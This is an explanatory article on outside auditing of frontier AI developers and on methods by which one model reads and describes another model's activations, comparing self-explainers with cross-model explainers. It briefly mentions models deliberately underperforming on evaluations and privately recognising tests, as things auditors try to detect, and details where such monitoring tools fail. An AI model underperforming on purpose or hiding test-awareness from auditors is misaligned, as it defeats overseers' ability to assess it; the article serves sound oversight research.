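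Anthropic's August risk report shows what readers can lose when they see only the public version, and how an evaluator can restore part of it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15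 were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a judgement nobody could have reached with much confidence from the public version alone.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that judgements of this kind are not enough. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra admits that METR's Hugging Face report fell somewhat short of this, because it described its methods but did not include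 its prompts or code.

Audits based on activations would be particularly difficult to publish. An explainer's descriptions might refer to a confidential system prompt or training document, and a developer with redaction rights could then remove the descriptions that supported the auditor's conclusion. The auditor could disclose the removal if its agreement allowed, but other researchers could not check the interpretation. It would help to agree before the audit which descriptions the developer may withhold and whether a third party could examine them in confidence.

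Some critics think the arrangement is too weak to matter. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company could not withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this unfavourably with the independence rules for accountants.

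Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic set out its terms, and some later events count against the harsher reading. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, although it did accept free use of the company's models. It then prominently flagged Anthropic's redactions and publicly questioned the company's wording. A merely friendly evaluator would probably have done neither. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

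### What the law requires

The most detailed public rules on access for evaluators are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the Code does not spell out what this involves in practice. Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels to match these three standards, so on their reading, access to activations falls in the "more innovative" category. Signatories may, but need not, offer it to reduce the risk that evaluators miss a capability or a model's deliberate underperformance.

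Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least Access Level 1. One measure requires signatories to give outside evaluators the versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, along with its chains of thought, so that they can monitor it after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators doing full risk assessments should get the same access, since the security risks are similar. An appendix to the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and calls for evaluation teams to receive training data and past test results where these are relevant to the risk and the method. Charnock and colleagues accept that others may read the Code differently, and they intend their access levels to change as practice does. If developers began to provide activations routinely, this access could go from being innovative to being the state of the art, and the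 Code's standard for appropriate access might then change too.

American state laws have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they approach catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. As signed, neither law gave outside auditors a right to see a model's internals.

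Voluntary commitments fill some of the gap. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but that pledge doesn't specify what the auditors will see. A standard called AEF-1 is more specific about access, calling for enough technical access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An auditor checking whether a model recognises tests without saying so could argue that this wording covers activations, since the model's text might not settle the question. However, the standard does not list which access each question needs, so the developer could disagree. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also plans to propose ideas by mid-December 2026 for government backing of embedded evaluators, covering who pays for them, what they can see and how they stay independent.

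### Auditors with only an interface

Six people at Anthropic and four organisations at OpenAI are a small part of the field. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, when a developer gives an outsider more access than the public gets, it usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An academic group, a small testing firm or an evaluator in a country where the developer has no office has little to bargain with.

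Embedding more outsiders would help, but developers cannot embed everyone. Each outsider with deep access takes up staff time and adds to the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Developers therefore have reasons to keep the number small and to choose organisations they already know, whose independence critics are most likely to question.

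Outsiders also find it hard to check what the embedded evaluators report. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations difficult to compare. EconoTimes, reporting her remarks, notes that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, which developers of closed models are unlikely to share for this purpose. A recorded set of activations would be easier to share, and several auditors could examine the same set without each needing a place inside the company. They could repeat the analysis of the activations, but not the model run that produced them.

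Cross-model explanation would make the most difference to auditors who have only an interface to the model. An embedded evaluator can ask to use the developer's own explainer on the developer's machines. Auditors with only an interface would need it to return activations, as a research API could be built to do, and would also need their own model that could interpret those activations.

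## How can one model read another model's activations?

A language model converts its input into vectors and computes with those, so researchers can replace one token's vector with a vector from elsewhere and let the model continue. Explainers depend on this substitution. The methods differ in what researchers do to the vector before inserting it and in how much they train the explainer to use it. The earliest methods did not train the explainer.

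### Inserting an activation into a prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general procedure. Researchers run a model on some text and copy the activation at one token and layer. They then run the model on an unrelated prompt that contains a placeholder, replace the placeholder's activation with the copied one, and let the model continue the text. One such prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where "?" is the placeholder. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever is in the last position, so it writes the word that the copied activation represents.

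If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the target's activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $g_{k,s}$ is the explainer's vector at layer $k$ and the placeholder's position $s$, the procedure sets

$$g_{k,s} \leftarrow f(h_{\ell,t}),$$

where $f$ converts the activation before it goes in. When a model reads its own activations, $f$ can leave them unchanged. When the explainer is a different model, the choice of $f$ becomes the main difficulty.

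Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a prompt that asks for a description, and inserted the activation from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". When the activation came from the first two layers of Vicuna-13B, an open model, the description was "Country in the United Kingdom". When it came from the fifth layer, the output described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and from the sixth layer, it described Diana herself. The activation at "Wales" had gradually incorporated information from the words before it.

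Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, did much the same with a prompt that asks the model to summarise a message, putting the activation where the message should be. They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had used up what the activation contained. An activation for Mount Everest might produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", with the tourism added out of habit. They therefore scored each word $w_i$ by how much the activation raised its probability:

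$$\text{score}_i = P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_{<i}, h) - P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_{<i}).$$

A score near zero suggests that the word came from the explainer's writing habits. An auditor could calculate this score without asking the developer for anything more, because it requires only the explainer and the activation.

These methods take little compute, but a model that hasn't been trained for this task has never processed inputs in which a vector from its middle layers replaces an ordinary word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that inserting a vector this way can distort or lose important parts of the activation. In tests reported in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, both methods did far worse than trained explainers, especially at recovering facts.

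### Training on questions with known answers

To train an explainer, researchers need activations whose content they already know. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) produced these in quantity by giving the target an instruction, such as to reply with "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and recording its activations. A separate language model wrote a question about the target's behaviour, along with the correct answer. The explainer then learned to give that answer from the activations, without seeing the instruction. Some of the activations came from the user's message or the target's reply instead of the instruction, so the explainer had to learn to recognise the traces an instruction leaves in the activations for later text.

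Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this into a tool for general questions. The oracle's prompt states which layer the activations came from, then has one placeholder for each activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the vector $g_i$ already at its placeholder:

$$g_i' = g_i + \lVert g_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

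The fraction keeps the activation's direction but sets its length to one, and multiplying by $\lVert g_i \rVert$ makes it as long as the vector it is added to. Activations from different layers can vary a lot in length, and this scaling gives each one the same strength relative to that vector.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: the LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, and a task in which the oracle receives up to 20 activations and predicts the text just before or after them. The prediction task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training took 10 hours of computing on H100 chips for an oracle with eight billion weights and 90 hours on the newer H200s for one with 70 billion.

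Each oracle trained only on the original version of its target but could answer questions about versions that researchers had trained further. In the Taboo game, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the target's internals. If explainers built from a model other than the target also keep working after the target is updated, a developer would not have to release new activations with every version.

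Training questions matter a good deal. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) thought that the LatentQA questions encouraged vague answers and guesses, because the activations often didn't contain the details asked for. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but could plausibly be answered from the target's activations on that text. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310 on their benchmark, where zero is chance. Further changes, including using activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, raised it to 0.435.

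This better recipe is harder for an outside auditor to use because it requires the target's own reasoning as training text. An auditor without that reasoning would have to train on text written by people or other models, and might get a vaguer explainer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can train all these methods only on questions whose answers they can obtain. Nobody has a reliable set of activations labelled by whether the model privately suspected it was being tested, for example. An auditor who wants to know this has to train the explainer on other questions and hope that it generalises.

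### Training without an answer key

Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers by testing each description against the activation itself. Call the half that writes descriptions $D$ and the half that turns them back into activations $R$. The two train together to reduce the reconstruction loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(h)} \bigl[\, \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 \,\bigr],$$

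which is the average squared distance between an activation $h$ and the version that $R$ rebuilds from the description $z$. A description that leaves out something important about the activation usually makes it harder to rebuild.

The loss alone is difficult to interpret, because its size depends on how spread out the activations are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained,

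$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the descriptions were useless, $R$ could do no better than return the average every time, and the FVE would be 0. If the descriptions let it return $(0.7, 0.3)$ for the first and $(0.3, 0.7)$ for the second, the squared error would be $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$, and the FVE would be $1 - 0.18/0.5 = 0.64$. Perfect reconstruction would give 1.

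Training started with imitation because an untrained copy of the target wrote nonsense when given an activation. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised many snippets of text. The describer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The two halves are then trained differently. The reconstructor learns by regression, adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to the real activation. The describer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is words, which cannot be adjusted in small steps. For the open models, the describer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely. The finished autoencoders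 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. The loss does not require the description to be readable, so the two halves could in principle learn a private code. The warm start and a penalty for drifting away from the describer's earlier wording keep the descriptions in ordinary language. They still contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the input text mentions only his dynasty.

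The describer and the reconstructor both began as copies of the target, but the formula doesn't require this. An auditor could presumably start from another model and give the reconstructor a final layer that produces vectors of the target's length. The describer's input would then be in unfamiliar coordinates, which is a problem for any explainer built from a different model.

### What changes when the models differ

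In an early attempt to read activations across model families, *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) trained phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to answer yes-or-no questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It tested whether an explainer trained on other subjects, such as the sentiment of film reviews, could tell when Llama was lying. After training on sentiment alone, phi-2 was right about 75% of the time, but when training on emotions and language identification was added, its accuracy fell to just above chance. The results showed that reading across families was possible, but each figure averaged only two runs, and accuracy varied so much with the training data that an auditor could hardly have relied on it.

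An explainer from another family may differ from the model it explains in its number of layers and how it divides text into tokens, as well as in the length and coordinates of its vectors. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama-3.1-8B but only a fifth of the way through Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. One tokenizer might split "photoperiodism" into two pieces and another into four, so the tenth vector from each model would follow a different amount of text.

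The simplest remedy for the mismatch in lengths and coordinates is a linear map. Li and colleagues multiply the target's vector by a matrix of learned numbers,

$$f(h) = \Pi_\ell \, h, \qquad \Pi_\ell \in \mathbb{R}^{d_E \times d_T},$$

where $d_T$ is the length of the target's vectors and $d_E$ the length of the explainer's. Each layer $\ell$ of the target has its own matrix.

Imagine a target whose vectors have three numbers and an explainer whose vectors have two. In the target, the first number records how strongly the text is about a city, and the second and third together record how French it is. In the explainer, the first number stands for "French" and the second for "city". A suitable matrix is

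$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Pi \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The explainer receives $(2, 3)$, which means "French, and a city" in its own coordinates. But the map also turns the target vector $(3, 5, -1)$ into $(2, 3)$. If the target used the difference between its second and third numbers to record something else, such as whether the text looked like a test, the map would erase that information. Any linear map from Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 numbers to a single vector of Qwen3-4B's length, 2,560, loses at least 1,536 independent directions. Training tends to keep the directions that help with the training questions, which may not be the ones an auditor cares about later.

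Li and colleagues trained the map together with the explainer. For Llama-3.1-70B, they also tried fitting the map beforehand by running both models on the same text and choosing $\Pi_\ell$ to make $\lVert h^E - \Pi_\ell h^T \rVert$ small, where $h^T$ and $h^E$ are the two models' activations at the same token. This raised the explainer's score on descriptions of the 8B model's features from 63.9 to 74.1 out of 100. On whole activations, which the explainer had not trained on, the score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 on a different measure. The 8B and 70B models share a tokenizer, so their vectors could be paired token by token. If a closed model used its own tokenizer, the developer would have to tell the auditor which part of the text each vector came from.

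*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) deals with the number of layers by matching relative depth, so that a layer halfway through one model corresponds to a layer halfway through the other. Its map is affine, meaning that it also adds a constant: $f(h) = Ah + b$. Once an auditor has such a map, an existing explainer can describe features of the new model without new training examples for that model. A feature is a direction $v$ that researchers add to an activation, so the conversion uses only the change it causes,

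$$f(h + v) - f(h) = Av,$$

and the constant drops out.

### A shared explainer with an adapter for each target

*Universal Activation Verbalizer*, published in May 2026, replaces the single matrix with a larger adapter. In its standard set-up, Qwen3-4B explains an activation from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

The adapter first uses a linear map to turn the activation's 4,096 numbers into eight vectors of 2,560 numbers each, or 20,480 in all, so the map doesn't have to discard anything. The adapter also has 64 learned vectors, called queries, which act as slots for its output. Each query takes a weighted mixture of the eight vectors, with weights that depend on the activation, and a small network processes the result. The adapter does this twice, then outputs 64 soft tokens, which are vectors of the same length as Qwen's word vectors but need not correspond to any word. Qwen receives them as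 input, followed by an ordinary written question. The adapter has about 241 million trainable weights, far fewer than Qwen's four billion.

In the first stage of training, Qwen's weights stay fixed and the adapter learns to make the source text recoverable. If the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the activation comes from the last token, Qwen should be able to write those five words from the soft tokens. For an activation at token $i$, with soft tokens $z_1, \dots, z_{64}$, the loss is

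$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\frac{1}{i+1} \sum_{j=0}^{i} \log p(t_j \mid z_1, \dots, z_{64}, t_{<j}).$$

This loss penalises the explainer when it gives a low probability to the correct next token $t_j$. The explainer sees the correct text so far at every step, so some tokens are easy to guess without the activation. After "Paris is the capital", most language models would predict "of". The activation matters most for words such as "Paris", which nothing else in the prompt suggests.

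The second stage teaches the explainer to answer questions. It trains the adapter further, together with a LoRA add-on to Qwen, and computes the loss on the answer instead of the source text. Another model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the questions from the source texts under rules meant to prevent giveaways. For example, a question about a Wikipedia entry had to say "this person" instead of the name and could not quote four or more consecutive words from the passage.

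The researchers trained the adapter on about 357,000 of the 469,000 first-stage texts and set others aside. The 950,000 second-stage questions cover about 245,000 texts. Both stages help. When the researchers skipped the first, the answers got worse on every measure. When they kept the LoRA add-on but removed the adapter's output, the explainer remained fairly good at classification questions but became much weaker on facts, which suggests that it had learned to answer some questions from their wording alone.

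An auditor will probably want to add new kinds of questions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested this by teaching fact retrieval to an explainer that already handled classification and summaries. Training on fact retrieval alone made the explainer noticeably worse at its earlier tasks, but training on old and new questions together mostly prevented this. The auditor would therefore need to keep the original questions and activations, which the developer might prefer to have deleted.

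### Moving to a new target

The researchers also tested a shortcut they call adapter-only transfer. They trained an adapter and a LoRA add-on for one target, froze the whole explainer, including the add-on, and trained only a new adapter for the next target. An explainer trained to answer questions about Llama could then answer questions about Qwen, and vice versa, with at most a moderate loss of accuracy.

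This would suit outside auditors. Several auditors could build one explainer on open models, publish it and look for its weaknesses before any developer released activations. For a closed model, they would then need only a new adapter. The explainer would contain nothing learned from the developer's model, and because it would stay the same between audits, results would be easier to compare.

The cost is modest. For a target with 12 billion weights, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares a self-explainer of that size with an explainer of four billion:

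| GPU-hours for one pass through the training data | Self-explainer, 12 billion weights | Different model, 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one: reconstructing text | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Stage two: answering questions | 26.5 | 11.6 |

The standard recipe uses at most 16 passes in the first stage and 10 in the second, so the smaller explainer would take no more than about 160 GPU-hours for one layer of one target. Each layer needs its own adapter, so reading every layer would multiply that figure.

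Anthropic notes that answering one question about an activation also takes more computation than producing the activation did, because the explainer has to run again for every token of its answer. In the imagined audit of a coding model, describing each of the 100,000 vectors in 50 tokens would require the explainer to generate five million tokens. A smaller explainer would use less computation, and a probe could first pick out the vectors worth describing.

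Most of the saving in training comes from using stored activations, since no training signal has to pass back through the target. An outside auditor could do the same by choosing public texts, having the developer run its model on them once, and doing the rest elsewhere. At two bytes per number, storing one vector of 4,096 numbers for each of the 469,000 texts would take less than four gigabytes, about a quarter of the size of Llama-3.1-8B's weights at the same precision.

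The largest target model in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* has 34 billion weights. The training texts are short passages from encyclopaedias, news, reviews, tweets and similar sources. An auditor studying a model that works on software for hours would need activations from much longer inputs.

### What the explainer's answer means

An explainer's answer reflects what it could recover with the activation's help, which may be more than the activation contained. Suppose an auditor inserts an activation for "France" into the prompt "The capital of X is", and the explainer answers "Paris". The activation might have contained Paris, or it might have contained only France, with the explainer supplying the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information. In self-explanation, that information comes from a model that started out the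 same as the target, but in cross-model explanation it comes from a model with different training, which may have learned facts that the target didn't.

An explainer can also recover the source text and work out an answer from that. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and common in existing explainers. A good score on questions about a text therefore does not show that the explainer has learned anything about how the target processed it.

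An activation can also hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, as Barez and colleagues note. To find out whether the target uses a piece of information, researchers can remove it and see whether the target behaves differently. If a direction $w$ stands for the suspicion of being tested, for instance, they replace the activation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

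which has no component along $w$, and let the target continue. A clear change in behaviour would be evidence that the target was using the information. If nothing changed, the auditor still couldn't rule it out, because the target may hold the same information in more than one place. Like the edit to the rabbit rhyme, this test requires the developer to allow changes to the activations while the model runs.

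## How much accuracy is lost when the explainer is a different model?

An explainer built from a different model usually does worse than a copy of the target, but estimates of the lost accuracy range from almost none to almost all. In one comparison, a small Qwen model answered questions about Llama's activations nearly as well as Llama did. In another, accuracy on one task fell from 0.79 to 0.00 when the explainer came from a different model family. Most of the variation between estimates seems to come from how researchers trained the connection between the two models and how much their tests differed from that training.

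### The privileged access hypothesis

Belinda Li and colleagues ran the fullest test. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They tested this on three tasks, using questions about a model's internals whose answers they could check.

In the feature task, the explainer receives a direction from the target's residual stream and describes the inputs that activate it. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" activate the direction, a good answer is "city names". In the patching task, the researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of" but swap in some activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's answer will change, and to what. In the hint task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The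 answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint.

The main feature experiment used Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The researchers took features and their descriptions from a public collection, trained five models as explainers, and held back 1,550 features for testing. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how closely each new description matched the reference. The researchers also tested the explainers on two kinds of vector not used in training: whole activations from web text, and the difference between two activations from sentences with different subjects.

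These vectors have no reference descriptions, so the researchers scored them another way. For a vector $v$ with description $E$, a separate simulator model reads only the description and predicts how active $v$ will be at each token $t$ of a text $x$. The score is the correlation between this prediction, $\hat a$, and the real activity:

$$\text{score}(E) = \operatorname{corr}_t\bigl(\langle h_{\ell,t}(x),\, v\rangle,\; \hat a(x,t,E)\bigr).$$

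If the description is "city names", for example, the simulator should predict high activity at "Paris" and low activity at "bread". The table multiplies all scores by 100. The scores in the first column come from the judge, and those in the other two come from the simulator.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
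| Llama-3-8B, the previous release | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map started at random | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Qwen scored only six points below Llama on features, but less than half as high as Llama on whole activations. It also scored well below the nearest-neighbour lookup on whole activations. The lookup finds the training feature most similar to the new vector and repeats its description. An auditor explaining whole activations would have done better with the lookup than with this Qwen explainer.

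The feature scores are also rather noisy. When a person checked 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero, only about 27 were clear mistakes by the explainer, while more than 40 scored zero because the reference descriptions were poor. The scores therefore understate how good the explainers are, and it is hard to know what a six-point difference means in practice. The gap on whole activations is more worrying because that score does not use the faulty references.

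The table also shows that the explainer doesn't have to be an exact copy of the target. Llama-3-8B, a separately released model with the same architecture and very similar training, did as well as the target. When the researchers made Gemma-2-9B the target, its instruction-tuned version scored higher on features (57.1) than Gemma-2-9B itself (43.5) or Llama-3.1-8B (34.5), because it is closely related to the target and has better general skills.

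Belinda Li and colleagues think accuracy depends on how similar the two models' activations are. They ran each explainer and the target on the same text and compared the vectors. Similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the Instruct version, 21% for the 70B model with its fitted map, and 0.1% for Qwen. The explainers rank in the same order by their scores on whole activations. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the two results for the 70B model support the idea more directly, because the explainer stayed the same and only the starting map changed.

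### Less data, bigger gap

A different model also needs more training examples. With about 1,000 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. For whole activations, this works out to scores of about 44 for Llama and 10 for Qwen.

A developer worried about leaks would prefer to release a small sample of activations. This is a problem for the security case, because an outsider's explainer is furthest behind the developer's own self-explainer when the sample is small. The self-explainer would still do well with that little data.

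### Predicting what the target will do

In the other two tasks, the explainer had to predict the target's behaviour. The figures give the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
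| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen3-8B) |

Qwen explained itself more accurately than Llama explained it in every comparison. Training was essential, since an untrained Qwen scored only 5.0% on the patching task and 8.9% on the hint task. The widest gap between the two explainers, 25 points, was on the hint task, where the explainer sees only the question and the hint. Llama cannot have lost those points by misreading Qwen's activations, because the task doesn't include any.

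A check on the patching task supports the same conclusion. When the researchers trained Qwen to predict its own patching results without showing it the inserted activation, it still scored 59.9, ahead of Llama with the activation. Most of Qwen's advantage evidently came from being the same model as the target, and only about four points came from reading the activation. The gaps on these two tasks are therefore weaker evidence about reading another model's activations than their size suggests.

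### When the gap nearly closes

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares the two kinds of explainer on questions about text a model has read. Llama-3.1-8B was again a target, and each explainer received one activation from layer 27. The main measure is BERTScore, which uses a language model's embeddings to measure how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer. An untrained Llama reading its own activations scored below zero.

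| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Classification | Facts | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B, fully trained on Llama's activations | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B, only the adapter trained on them | 0.321 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.346 |

With full training, Qwen lost almost no accuracy on classification and gist, and a little on facts, although it has half as many weights as Llama. It scored about the same as a Llama self-explainer trained by the LatentQA method (0.370) and slightly better than an activation oracle built from Llama (0.362). Adapter-only transfer, which takes less training, lowered the score by a further 0.023.

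Larger explainers mostly scored higher. Qwen models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights scored 0.323, 0.369, 0.368 and 0.388 on Llama's activations. The largest slightly beat Llama's own score of 0.379 and also did better on word overlap. This is the best evidence that an auditor with a stronger model could make up for not having a copy of the target. The explainer can also be much smaller than the target, as Qwen3-4B scored 0.377 on activations from Yi-1.5-34B.

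Neither kind of explainer was very accurate. On factual questions, the word overlap between answer and reference was 0.295 for Llama and 0.265 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores understate accuracy because many of the questions have short answers that an explainer can word differently. Even so, an auditor could not rely on either model for a particular fact.

### A failure across families

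A second group, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, found a far larger loss (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026). Most of their experiments concern where an explainer's answers come from, but one tested whether Mistral's Ministral-8B can read Llama-3.1-8B's activations. They trained Ministral by the LatentQA method, using Llama's activations instead of its own, then asked it for facts about things mentioned in a text, such as a country's currency. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

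| | Llama reads Llama | Ministral reads Ministral | Ministral reads Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Country a dish comes from | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Company behind a product | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

The first and last columns use activations from layer 15, and the middle column averages layers 1 to 15. (Llama's average over those layers on the currency task is the 0.79 quoted above.) Ministral has enough knowledge of currencies and athletes, since it does about as well as Llama when it interprets its own activations, but it did not learn to interpret Llama's.

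The researchers also tried Patchscopes, with a learned map between the two models. Ministral scored between 0.00 and 0.14, but Llama scored only 0.04 to 0.22 on itself in the same set-up, so this result is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by changing models. Millicent Li and colleagues conclude that reading across model families needs more work, but they don't claim it is impossible.

### Why the results differ

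The most obvious difference is the training that connected the models. Ministral had no separate stage for learning Llama's coordinates, so it had to learn them from the same examples that taught it to answer questions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* had a first stage for this, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because its explainer's performance did not collapse without that stage. The large adapter and the number of questions probably matter too. Belinda Li and colleagues' method falls in between, with a linear map and, for the 70B model, some fitting in advance.

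The number of layers explains less. The single-layer adapters in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* have a narrower task than an explainer that covers the whole model. Millicent Li and colleagues tested the cross-family explainer at only one layer, but Llama still scored 0.78 on currencies when explaining its own activations at that layer.

Questions also differ in what the explainer needs to know to answer them. A question about the gist of a text has the same answer whichever model read it, so the explainer only needs to recover the text. The answer to a question about what the target would do without a hint depends on the target's own habits and mistakes. This difference helps explain why *Universal Activation Verbalizer* found small gaps and the hint experiment found large ones. It doesn't explain Ministral's failure, because a country's currency also doesn't depend on which model read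 the text.

All three studies also fit another pattern, in which different-model explainers did tolerably well on material like their training data and badly on anything else. Qwen came within six points of Llama on new features of the kind it had trained on, but did very badly on whole activations, which it had never seen. Ministral's test used facts that its training questions didn't cover. The Qwen explainer that nearly matched Llama was both trained and tested on classification, facts and gist. One explainer's BERTScore on facts was 0.361 when its training included factual questions and 0.143 when it didn't.

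Self-explainers have the same problem, but they seem to do better on unfamiliar material, perhaps because they already have the coordinates and don't have to infer them from examples. Performance on unfamiliar material should matter more to an auditor than average scores, because a search for an unknown flaw would use the explainer on the sort of material where a different model has done worst.

### What the advantage means

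Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the advantage called "privileged access" follows from a model's architecture, not from an ability to look inward that outsiders lack. On their account, a model's processing takes place in its own coordinates, which any other model must first learn to translate. A copy would therefore do better even if it couldn't monitor itself.

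Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a state inside the model that represents another of its states. Accurate reports don't establish that such a state exists. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded some length, and it would often be right without monitoring anything in the relevant sense. They also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better. In one case they scored 0.57, compared with 0.48 for Gemma-3-27B predicting labels about itself.

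Much of Belinda Li and colleagues' evidence fits the critique. If the target had a special view of itself, its sibling Llama-3-8B should not have matched it, and fitting a map in advance should not have helped the 70B model so much. The researchers themselves say similar activations are the likely cause, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call the result.

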